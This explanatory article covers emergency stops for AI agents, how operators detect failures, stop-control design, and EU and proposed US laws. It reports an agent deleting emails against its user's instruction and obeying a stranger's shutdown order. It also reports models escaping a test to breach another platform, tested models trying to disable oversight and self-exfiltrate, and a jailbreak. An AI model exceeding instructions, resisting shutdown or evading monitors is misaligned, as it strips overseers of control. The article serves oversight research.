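# Emergency stops for AI systems and the problem of noticing when to use them

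## What an emergency stop is and what must happen before it works

An emergency stop is a control, such as the red button on a factory machine, that quickly halts a machine or other system and leaves it in a safe state. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international design standard for such controls, requires that "a single human action" start the stop, that the stop override every other operation of the machine, and that the person pressing it not have to think through the effects first. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a lathe can hit the button without asking anyone or knowing why the guard failed.

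People who supervise AI agents have stop controls too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Its supervisor typically watches text scroll up a screen and can interrupt with a key or a click. If the agent is deleting files that its user needs, the text looks much as it would if the user wanted those files gone. The button may work as well as the one on the lathe, but nothing on the screen signals trouble the way the sleeve does.

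### From failure to halt

Seven things have to happen in order:

1. A failure begins.
2. The failure produces a visible sign.
3. Someone receives the sign.
4. That person recognises it as a failure.
5. The person decides to stop the system.
6. The person triggers the control.
7. The system reaches a safe state.

Detection, the fourth step, is recognising that the system is failing. It takes more than receiving a sign, because an operator (the person who can trigger the stop) may look straight at a sign and take it for normal work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division, in which monitoring succeeds only if the relevant cues are available and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. Intervening then requires a person who is able to act and an action that is feasible at that moment.

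An invented case shows how easily the chain breaks. A clinic asks an agent to clear duplicate patient records out of its database. Whenever two records share a surname, date of birth and address, the agent assumes they belong to one patient and deletes the older one. If twins live together, this deletes one twin's record. A receptionist has a working stop button on her screen, but she has no reason to press it until she notices the mistake.

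The clinic's stop button can work properly and still not prevent a wrong deletion. If the screen shows only a running count of duplicates removed, the receptionist can't see the mistake, because deleting a twin's record raises the count just as deleting a true duplicate does. If the screen lists names instead, she may be at the front desk with a patient while the list scrolls past. She may read the line but take two first names that differ by a few letters for two spellings of one name. She may suspect twins but let the agent run, because the manager wants the job done by five and stopping means starting again from the first record. She may be out of the building when she becomes suspicious, with a phone app that has no stop button. Or she may stop the agent in time, but the deletions it had already scheduled on the backup server still run at midnight.

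Breaks late in the chain are easier to document because someone was there to describe them. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* gives one common cause: people tend to avoid the emergency stop because the interruption may be costly and the restart slow. That does not explain every case. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) describes an escalator at a station near Boston that trapped a man by his shirt on 27 February 2026, tightening the cloth round his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly, but none pressed the marked stop button. An employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. When the same escalator trapped another rider that July, after the transit authority had run a campaign about the buttons, someone used the stop within about two minutes. Two incidents cannot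 prove that the campaign made the difference, but they show that a visible hazard and a button within reach are not enough to ensure that someone presses it.

Summer Yue's attempt to stop an AI agent from deleting her emails failed at the sixth step. Yue, whom Krebs on Security (2026) identifies as the director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, had told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting them anyway. Willison (2026), a software developer, described the screenshots. Yue asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 PM, told it not to do that at 6:01, and ordered it to stop at 6:02 and 6:03, while the commands kept running. She had detected the failure by 6:01 at the latest, but she had no working control on her phone and had to run to the computer to stop the agent.

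The last step is to reach a safe state, a condition in which the halted system can do no further harm. Cutting the power does not always achieve this. ISO notes that brakes and magnetic chucks, which grip a workpiece by magnetism, may have to keep running through a stop. Chemical plants are harder to stop safely. Perez explains that the running process keeps heat and pressure in check, and an abrupt halt can cause the release that the operators fear, so they have to shut the plant down in a set order. After an AI agent is halted, the tasks it scheduled and the instructions it sent to other programs remain in effect, and someone has to cancel each of them.

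Each step depends on the one before, so the chances multiply. Suppose that once a failure has begun, each of the six remaining steps succeeds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones have. The probability that all six succeed is then 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Perfecting the button, so that the sixth and seventh steps never fail, raises this to 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The other third of failures still go unstopped because an earlier step fails. These figures are only illustrative, but even a perfect control cannot stop more failures than people notice and decide to stop.

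### Hits, misses and false alarms

To measure how well someone recognises failures, researchers borrow signal detection theory from the psychology of perception. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check AI outputs. Each case in front of the operator is either a failure or harmless, and the operator either treats it as a failure or lets it pass. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are failures:

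| | Operator treats it as a failure | Operator lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Real failure (20) | Hit: 15 | Miss: 5 |
| Harmless action (980) | False alarm: 49 | Correct pass: 931 |

The hit rate is the share of real failures that the operator notices, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the operator treats as failures, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. Because harmless actions are so much more common than failures, even this low rate makes 49 of the operator's 64 alarms false, about three in four. An operator with that record has some reason to hesitate the next time.

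Neither rate means much without the other, since an operator who halted every action would have a perfect hit rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which sets out how to test people's skill in working with AI, warns that a test scoring only hits "rewards suspicion". It separates skill from suspicion with two standard quantities:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

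H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a distance along the normal curve, in standard deviations. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the person tells failures from harmless cases, and the criterion c measures how reluctant the person is to call anything a failure. For the operator in the table, d′ is about 2.3 and c is about 0.5. A colleague who catches 18 of the 20 failures but also halts 147 harmless actions has a d′ of about 2.3 too, but her c is about −0.1. She is no better at telling failures from harmless actions, but she stops the agent more readily. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a needless stop.

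The distinction matters because human monitors are known to notice fewer rare targets as a long watch goes on. *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on this decline, points out that either falling sensitivity or growing reluctance to respond could cause it, and that researchers cannot tell which from tasks with hardly any false alarms. An employer would want to know, because telling tired staff to press more readily may help if they have grown reluctant, but will mostly cause more false alarms if they can no longer tell failures from normal work.

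### Detection delay

The table leaves out time. Detection delay is the time between the start of a failure and someone or something recognising it. In the clinic, it runs from the first deleted twin to the receptionist's first real suspicion, and a faster button would not shorten it.

Detecting a change sooner generally means accepting more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a stream of random readings that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. From reading 500 onwards, their average rises to 0.1, a shift too small to see in a plot. A procedure called CUSUM can detect it by keeping a running total of the evidence for a change. It resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative, and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. With the threshold at 2, the alarm came 60 readings after the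 change. A threshold of 1 would allow much quicker detection, but it would also have set off a false alarm at reading 112. The 60-reading delay would last two months at one reading a day, or one second at 60 readings a second.

There is also a floor under the delay. Let α be the number of false alarms per reading that the operator will tolerate. When α is small, no procedure can bring the average delay, for a failure that begins at the least convenient moment, much below

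|log α| / D

where D measures how different the readings from a failing system are from normal ones. Tolerating fewer false alarms lengthens the wait. So does a small D, which means that the failures hardest to catch quickly are those that look most like ordinary work. This result also assumes that the observer knows in advance what normal and failing readings look like. The receptionist has no such knowledge, and an agent's failure may contain no single bad reading at all: one of Perez's scenarios is an assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, so that no one step justifies a stop.

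### Who or what stops the system

So far a person has done the stopping, but an automatic trigger can halt the system or alert staff without waiting for anyone to notice a problem. The trigger operates outside the system's own judgement. Process plants rely on such triggers. Sensors measure the process, and when a reading crosses a threshold, control logic closes valves and brings the plant to its safe state. In effect, the people who chose what to measure and where to set the limit did the recognising and deciding beforehand. However, a failure that changes none of the measured quantities goes undetected. A rule that halts the clinic's agent after 50 deletions in an hour would catch a rapid mass deletion of the database but miss the slow deletion of twins' records.

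The last source of a stop is the agent itself, which can pause to ask a question, report a problem or decline to go on. Anthropic analyzed 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Few of these pauses resemble an emergency stop. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

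A more basic difficulty is that an agent has to recognise its own failure using the same information and reasoning that produced it. The twins satisfy the clinic agent's rule, so nothing prompts the agent to ask a question. In Yue's account, the size of her inbox set off compaction, in which the software condenses a long session to fit the model's limited working memory, and the agent lost the instruction that should have made it wait.

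### Failures that nobody recognises

Some of the writing on emergency stops concerns a separate and serious problem, which is that sometimes nobody can stop the system. Perez devotes much of his argument to this problem, because a capable agent may work out how the stop mechanism operates and act to defeat it, and because no single company or official controls every part of a system spread across models, tools and cloud services. For his study, two language models coded about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he analyzed, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, the models coded the reason as a lack of legal authority or technical capacity.

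Being able to stop a system is a separate problem from knowing that there is something to stop. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) counts both among the conditions that an overseer has to meet. Causal power is the ability to change what the system does, and a malfunctioning stop button takes it away. Epistemic access is knowing what to do and when to do it, and a person can lack it even when the button works. What follows concerns failures that nobody recognises in time, which can happen even when the system obeys and the control works. They also require a different kind of test. An engineer can check whether a system will halt by pressing the button. To find out whether an operator would have pressed it, she has to plant failures among ordinary work without telling the operator, then record the hits, the false alarms and the time taken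 to respond.

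## How stop controls for AI systems are built

Factory machines had emergency stops long before software agents did, and their designers had to settle what happens to the power. IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, recognises three kinds of stop. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* define them in much the same way:

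- Category 0 cuts the power at once to the actuators, the motors and other parts that produce motion.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled halt, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

Braking a heavy wheel with its motor can stop it sooner than cutting the power first, which may leave the wheel spinning for some time. A manual by the motor manufacturer JVL quotes the rule that an emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine. Category 2 suits an ordinary pause. The European Commission explains in its guide to EU machinery law that a control fault could restart a machine that still has power, so the control system has to check that the machine stays stopped. Brakes, magnetic chucks and cooling systems may have to keep working even during an emergency stop.

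ISO classes the emergency stop as "a complementary protective measure" and forbids designers from using it as a substitute for other safeguards. The European Commission's guide explains that this is because an emergency stop "does not itself provide protection". A guard over a blade keeps hands out whether or not anyone is watching, while an emergency stop does nothing until someone presses it in response to a hazard. By then, it may only make the injury less severe.

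Software agents are more likely to have documented stop controls than documented isolation, which limits what an agent can reach. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found documented pause or stop controls for 20 of them and a documented sandbox or similar isolation for only 9. Another 9 had no documented guardrails.

### Where a stop takes hold

An agent consists of a model and the program that runs it. The model only produces text. Perez explains that if a user asks the agent to send an email, the model outputs a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. The program is conventional software, so an operator can stop it by ordinary means, such as closing the account or cutting the connection, regardless of what the model outputs.

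An order typed into the chat, by contrast, reaches the model as more text to process. Yue's messages from her phone were orders of this kind, and the deletions continued. It can also be unclear who is giving a typed order. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger told it to. The agent checked only the stranger's display name, which matched the owner's. TechTarget, a technology publication, advises companies to build the stop control outside the model's reasoning, where the agent can't ignore or disable it.

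### From one task to every copy of a model

Stop controls range from pressing a key to interrupt one task to withdrawing a model from all its users. The speeds below are rough because they depend on how each company built its system.

| Control | Who can trigger it | How fast it acts | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt one task | The user at the screen | Seconds | Commands already sent, background jobs, other agents it started |
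| End the session | The user or an administrator | Seconds | Scheduled jobs, other sessions of the same agent |
| Revoke credentials and tools | Whoever administers the account or service | When the service next checks the credential | The model, and any access that nobody revoked |
| Stop the servers | The company deploying the agent, or the data centre | Minutes | Copies on other servers, jobs in outside systems |
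| Withdraw the model | The developer that hosts it | Within hours | Copies that others hold, jobs in outside systems |

A user can interrupt a task quickly because they are already there and need nobody's permission, but not every product allows it. With two of the five browser agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, the user can't easily intervene between giving the task and getting the result. Where an interrupt exists, it may not stop sub-agents, which are other agents that the first one has given parts of the work. OpenAI's 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* recommends that the original user be able to shut these down too. EU machinery law similarly requires the stop controls of linked machines to also halt related equipment if leaving it running would be dangerous.

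An administrator who can end a session remotely does not need the user to be at the screen. TechTarget describes a gentler option, the session quarantine, which suspends a conversation or a queue of transactions so that staff can correct the problem and resume. The *Index* found that on some business platforms the only choices are to stop every agent or to retract the whole deployment.

Revoking credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let a program use an account, can stop one type of action without stopping others. If a clinic withdraws an AI agent's permission to delete records, the agent can still search for duplicates and list them. It may keep requesting deletions, but the database will reject them. However, a service that checks keys only at login may keep accepting requests from an old session until it expires, and an administrator can't revoke a key without knowing that the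 agent has it.

The operator of a data centre can stop an agent when its user is unwilling or unable to. OpenAI suggests this as a form of redundancy, so that either the company that deploys the agent or the owner of the hardware could turn it off. The hardware owner would have to know roughly what agents it is running, which would somewhat reduce its customers' privacy. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that sells a more selective control, points out that shutting down the environment in which an agent runs takes minutes and also stops every healthy agent there.

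Anthropic carried out the widest kind of stop in June 2026. On 12 June, according to Perez, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not make so narrow a stop because it could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites a news report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Access returned in stages, ending with Fable's worldwide return on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order.

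### Why there is no single switch

Anthropic could withdraw its models by refusing customers' requests, because customers used them over the internet. A developer that publishes its model for download cannot do this, since anyone with a copy can run it on their own hardware.

Even a hosted model has "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The provider loads copies of the model onto many servers, often in several data centres. If one server fails, or someone shuts it down in an emergency, software sends its requests to another so that customers notice no interruption. The agent's program may be running on a customer's laptop, using tools that belong to other companies. Perez points out that when control is divided in this way, stopping the agent in one place can leave it running in another.

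The stop signal also has to reach the agent. If it travels over a network, a network fault can block it and leave a malfunctioning agent running. TechTarget recommends that an agent switch to a locked or limited mode whenever it loses contact with its controls.

One proposal would put the control in the hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes AI chips that need a valid operating licence. A security module on each data-centre chip would block it from operating unless the chip had up-to-date software and, where the rules required one, a current licence key. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the key periodically.

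The licensing scheme was meant mainly for export control, as a way to disable chips that a buyer had smuggled or bought illegally. As an emergency stop, it would be broad and possibly slow. If a regulator refused to renew a licence, the chip would keep running until its current key expired, which could take weeks if keys lasted a month. The chip would then stop all its work, including work unrelated to the failure.

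Chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already have many of the necessary features, but their makers generally did not design them to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the mechanism secure enough. Governments would also need to track who owns the chips and, in some cases, inspect them for tampering. Only the few allied countries that make up the supply chain for the most advanced chips would have to agree. The mechanism would not cover older chips without the module, although CNAS suggests that updates to the software built into exported chips could provide an early, weaker version.

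### Halting without doing new harm

A stop can do damage if it interrupts the system partway through a task. Suppose the clinic's agent merges two records by copying prescriptions from the older record into the newer one and then deleting the older. If the receptionist halts it after only some of the prescriptions have been copied, the newer record is incomplete, and a doctor who opens it may miss a drug the patient takes. A self-driving car that cuts its motor as soon as someone presses a button may stop in a fast lane, where traffic could hit it from behind. The car needs something closer to a category 1 stop, which would keep the power on until it reaches the roadside.

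Databases have long handled half-finished changes with transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If a halt interrupts a transaction, the database undoes the changes already made, which is called a rollback. If the clinic's merge ran as one transaction, halting it partway would leave both records as they were before it began.

Work that spans several companies' services rarely has this protection. OpenAI gives the example of an agent arranging a meeting for five people that is halted after sending two invitations. It suggests that the agent prepare a fallback before it starts, such as a script that warns those already invited that the meeting may not happen. Such a fallback is harder to keep ready during longer tasks, and OpenAI acknowledges that some fallbacks might need an agent to carry them out.

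A checkpoint, a saved copy of the system's state, lets staff undo more than the last interrupted step. If the receptionist discovers in the afternoon that the agent has been deleting twins' records, the clinic can restore its database from the night before, but it would lose every appointment that staff had entered since. Reversible actions avoid this loss. If the agent moves suspected duplicates to a holding folder instead, the receptionist can put a twin's record back without changing anything else. OpenAI proposes that actions which people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those they approve in advance.

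Reversibility gives people longer to notice a failure. If the holding folder keeps deleted records for 30 days, anyone who notices within that time that a twin's record is missing can recover it. That is far easier than catching each deletion as it happens. But restoring a checkpoint can't unsend an email or make a leaked password secret again. Perez, drawing on a 2025 survey of agent security by Su and colleagues, adds that many deployed agents lack rollback or the other safeguards that would contain such errors.

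### An agent kill switch in use

Like the red button, the controls described so far help a person trigger a stop and, within the limits of their reach, bring the system to a safe state, but someone still has to recognise the failure. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, which businesses can already buy, comes with a companion tool that also covers some of the steps before a stop is triggered.

MuleSoft sells a gateway that sits between a company's agents and the models they use. Agents reach the models through access points called model proxies, where they identify themselves with signed digital tokens. *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, part of the product's documentation, describes two components that an administrator installs on each proxy. Rogue Agent Detection examines the traffic and flags suspicious behaviour. A staff member then reviews the agent's history and either clears the flags or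 quarantines the agent. Agent Kill Switch refuses a quarantined agent's requests to the model.

According to MuleSoft's announcement, an operator can stop a single request, a session, one agent or, in an extreme case, a customer's whole account. They can do this from the product's console or from a chat program such as Slack. A soft stop lets work in progress finish, much like category 1, and a hard stop cuts traffic at once, much like category 0.

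MuleSoft's launch post says its kill switch blocks an agent across every model proxy simultaneously, but according to the documentation, the block covers only proxies on which an administrator has installed the kill switch. An agent can still get through a proxy that the administrator forgot. The post also says the stop will hold "even if the agent tries to evade it", but cites no test of this. A job that the agent has already scheduled in another system can still run without the model.

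MuleSoft's best argument concerns the decision to stop. Operators hesitate when the signs are ambiguous, the launch post observes, and a stop that they can undo in seconds makes it sensible to act on a suspicion. A simple calculation supports this. Let p be the probability that the agent is failing, L the loss that a stop would prevent, and C the cost of stopping a healthy agent. Stopping is the better choice on average when

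pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a failure would take 60 hours to repair and a needless stop would waste 20 hours. The operator should then stop the agent only when the chance of failure exceeds 25%. If restoring a healthy agent takes five minutes, the threshold falls to about 0.14%. In signal detection theory, easy reversal justifies a lower criterion for stopping, but it does not raise sensitivity, which is the operator's ability to tell a failing agent from a healthy one. The operator also needs some reason for suspicion, and the receptionist doesn't get one from seeing only a rising count of duplicates removed.

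The detection component could give staff that suspicion, since it alerts them to signs of trouble. Its built-in rules check for leaks of personal data, agents gaining more access than they should have, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. By default, it waits an hour after an alert before repeating the same finding about the same agent. This reduces noise somewhat, but staff who miss the first alert get no early reminder. A reviewer still has to judge whether the flagged behaviour is a failure.

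The built-in rules don't cover the clinic agent's error, because the agent has permission to delete the records and does so for the purpose its manager gave it. The clinic could write a custom rule that flags any deletion where the two first names differ, but only if someone there had already considered that two patients might be twins.

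## What laws ask of the stop control and of the person using it

A law can require a company to be able to stop its AI system without requiring anyone to notice when it should. The EU's AI Act requires both. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, focuses on the ability to stop. No company has had to comply with either yet, but the US government used an export law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

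### What Article 14 asks for

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies many of its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems. Article 14 covers human oversight of these systems, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text in five paragraphs.

The first requires the provider, which develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Oversight matters most where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

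The third paragraph requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer (the organisation using it) to carry out, or do both. The fourth lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, and its clauses match the later steps between a failure and a halt:

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Step it serves |
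|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it so as to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" | Receiving and recognising a sign |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output | Recognising |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Recognising |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Deciding |
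| (e) | Intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state | Triggering and reaching a safe state |

Three of the five clauses concern noticing a failure, so the drafters evidently did not assume that a person with a button would know when to press it. The stop clause doesn't specify the form of the control, so a software command could qualify. But the system must stop safely, and halting the clinic's agent halfway through merging two patient records might not meet that requirement.

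The duty to support detection is loose. The provider has to enable overseers to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate", but Article 14 sets no minimum hit rate, no limit on false alarms and no maximum delay. It also does not require the provider to plant failures and count how many an overseer catches. If the article applied to the clinic's agent, a running count of deletions would be hard to defend. A list of deleted names, along with a warning in the manual that the agent sometimes confuses relatives, might well be acceptable, even though the receptionist could still miss the twins.

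Clause (b) requires even less, because a person can know about automation bias and still succumb to it. Experiments on over-reliance have to settle how much awareness helps, since the wording of the law can't. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, an expert named Walter complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea". He says people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it can be unclear how a model reached its result.

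Article 26 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions.

Article 14 requires a specific check only in its fifth paragraph, which covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Nobody has to stop the system in time, because no action follows until they have checked. However, EU or national law can lift the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate. These are among the uses where a false match can do the most harm.

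### Which systems, and from when

Article 14 was due to apply to the first group of high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to the lateness of both the technical standards for how providers should comply and the national bodies that would assess compliance.

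There are now two compliance dates, according to Data Protection Report (2026). Stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III must comply from 2 December 2027. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of their uses. AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The missing standards matter for detection too, because they are the most likely place to find a practical definition of effective oversight.

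The Omnibus also narrowed the rules for products. An AI component is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant solely for efficiency, automation or convenience does not have one. The clinic's agent would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, since clearing out duplicate records is clerical work that Annex III does not list.

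*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* says the regulation moved machinery, including factory machines that use AI, to a list of products that EU law handles sector by sector. Each sector's own laws will "in due course" adopt requirements matching those of the AI Act, including Article 14.

The AI literacy duty already applies and could help staff notice failures, but the Omnibus weakened it. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to support its development.

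### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) came before the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 90 days after enactment to write rules for the largest AI companies.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. DHS would update both definitions every year. A clinic using an agent would have no duties under the bill, but the developer of the agent's model might.

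Each covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. DHS would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. It would have to weigh a national version of the safe-state problem, the risk that a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure.

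A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after it "becomes aware" of one. The bill recognises four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
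- The system escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal nobody intended in a high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

If DHS determined that such an incident "has occurred", it could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did), warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed, which DHS would verify. Breaking the rules could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day.

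The bill does not require companies to look for incidents. A company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so one that notices nothing has nothing to report. Subverting a monitoring mechanism counts as an incident, but the bill does not require a company to have such a mechanism. A company must preserve telemetry after an order, but the bill does not specify what it should record before then. This gap matters most for concealment, which a company without good monitoring is unlikely to discover.

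In a press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), one supporter, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, predicts that developers who can "monitor and shut down their agents" will release products faster and win customers. The bill would require only the ability to shut agents down, leaving that commercial incentive to encourage monitoring.

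By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before new members take their seats in January. In September, Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) reported that Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a Senate bill requiring shutdown mechanisms, but that senators in both parties expected no AI bill to move. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, explained, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

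### Testing the bill on the breach that prompted it

Lieu's office said the bill addresses the problems behind two recent incidents. One was a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. However, the bill might not have applied to that breach. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that it happened during an internal evaluation and involved one of OpenAI's GPT models and another model that the company had not released. As Broadband Breakfast pointed out, the bill covers only incidents that occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to third parties.

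DHS could contest both exclusions. The bill defines red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, as testing in "a controlled environment", and a model that has broken into another company's computers is no longer in one. But "other structured testing" has no such definition, and OpenAI could argue that its evaluation was still under way. OpenAI presumably qualifies as a covered company because of the models it sells, and DHS might argue that the company's duties then extend to every model large enough, including unreleased ones. The more natural reading is that they extend only to models on offer. DHS could settle that point by updating the definitions of covered companies and systems, but the bill gives it no similar power over the definition of an incident.

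Developers try to provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, so a duty to report every success would flood DHS with false alarms and might discourage testing. The testing exclusion avoids this, but it also exempts some of the earliest signs of trouble from reporting. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which supports the bill, cites controlled tests in which models tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. A company that saw such behaviour in its own structured tests would not have to tell DHS.

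### A stop ordered by the government

Lieu's second example was the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter, received at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, that ordered the company to cut off access for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, and said it had received only "verbal evidence" of one.

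Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable in a way that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. They had found a weakness that an attacker might use, and no operator had watched the system fail and decided to stop it. Anthropic said that nobody had shown the company a jailbreak that led to harm.

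Anthropic then tested how much the technique added. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. This account comes from the company under the order, and the government gave the public little to compare it with. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted at the time that officials had disclosed neither the order nor the reasons for it. The order was most likely based on a 2018 export control law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to chip exporters, but never one this broad.

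On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. The filter that Anthropic trained before Fable's return blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests than before.

The AI Kill Switch Act might not have authorised this stop either, although Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". A user's jailbreak fits none of the bill's four kinds of incident well. Fable had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from its monitors or caused mass harm. The closest is a system that alters its own safety restrictions, but here people had found a way round them. The researchers' work might also count as structured testing.

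### Objections and replies

Stan (2026) notes in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* that the Trump administration would decide when to use the new power. The June order shows why that worries critics. Just Security reported speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. Outsiders could not check this because the reasons for the order were secret.

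Anthropic objected to the evidence, arguing that a narrow potential jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Such a disruptive stop is justified only if harm is fairly likely or could be enormous. The government may have believed that this stop was justified, but it did not publish its reasoning. On 26 June a Commerce spokesman quoted by Fortune (2026) said only that the department had worked to keep America's lead in AI "while safeguarding our security".

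The bill's supporters reply that going without it would be worse. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down when they malfunction. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process". Just Security's analysis partly supports him, warning that without broader safety rules the Commerce Department may be left with one-off private orders. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

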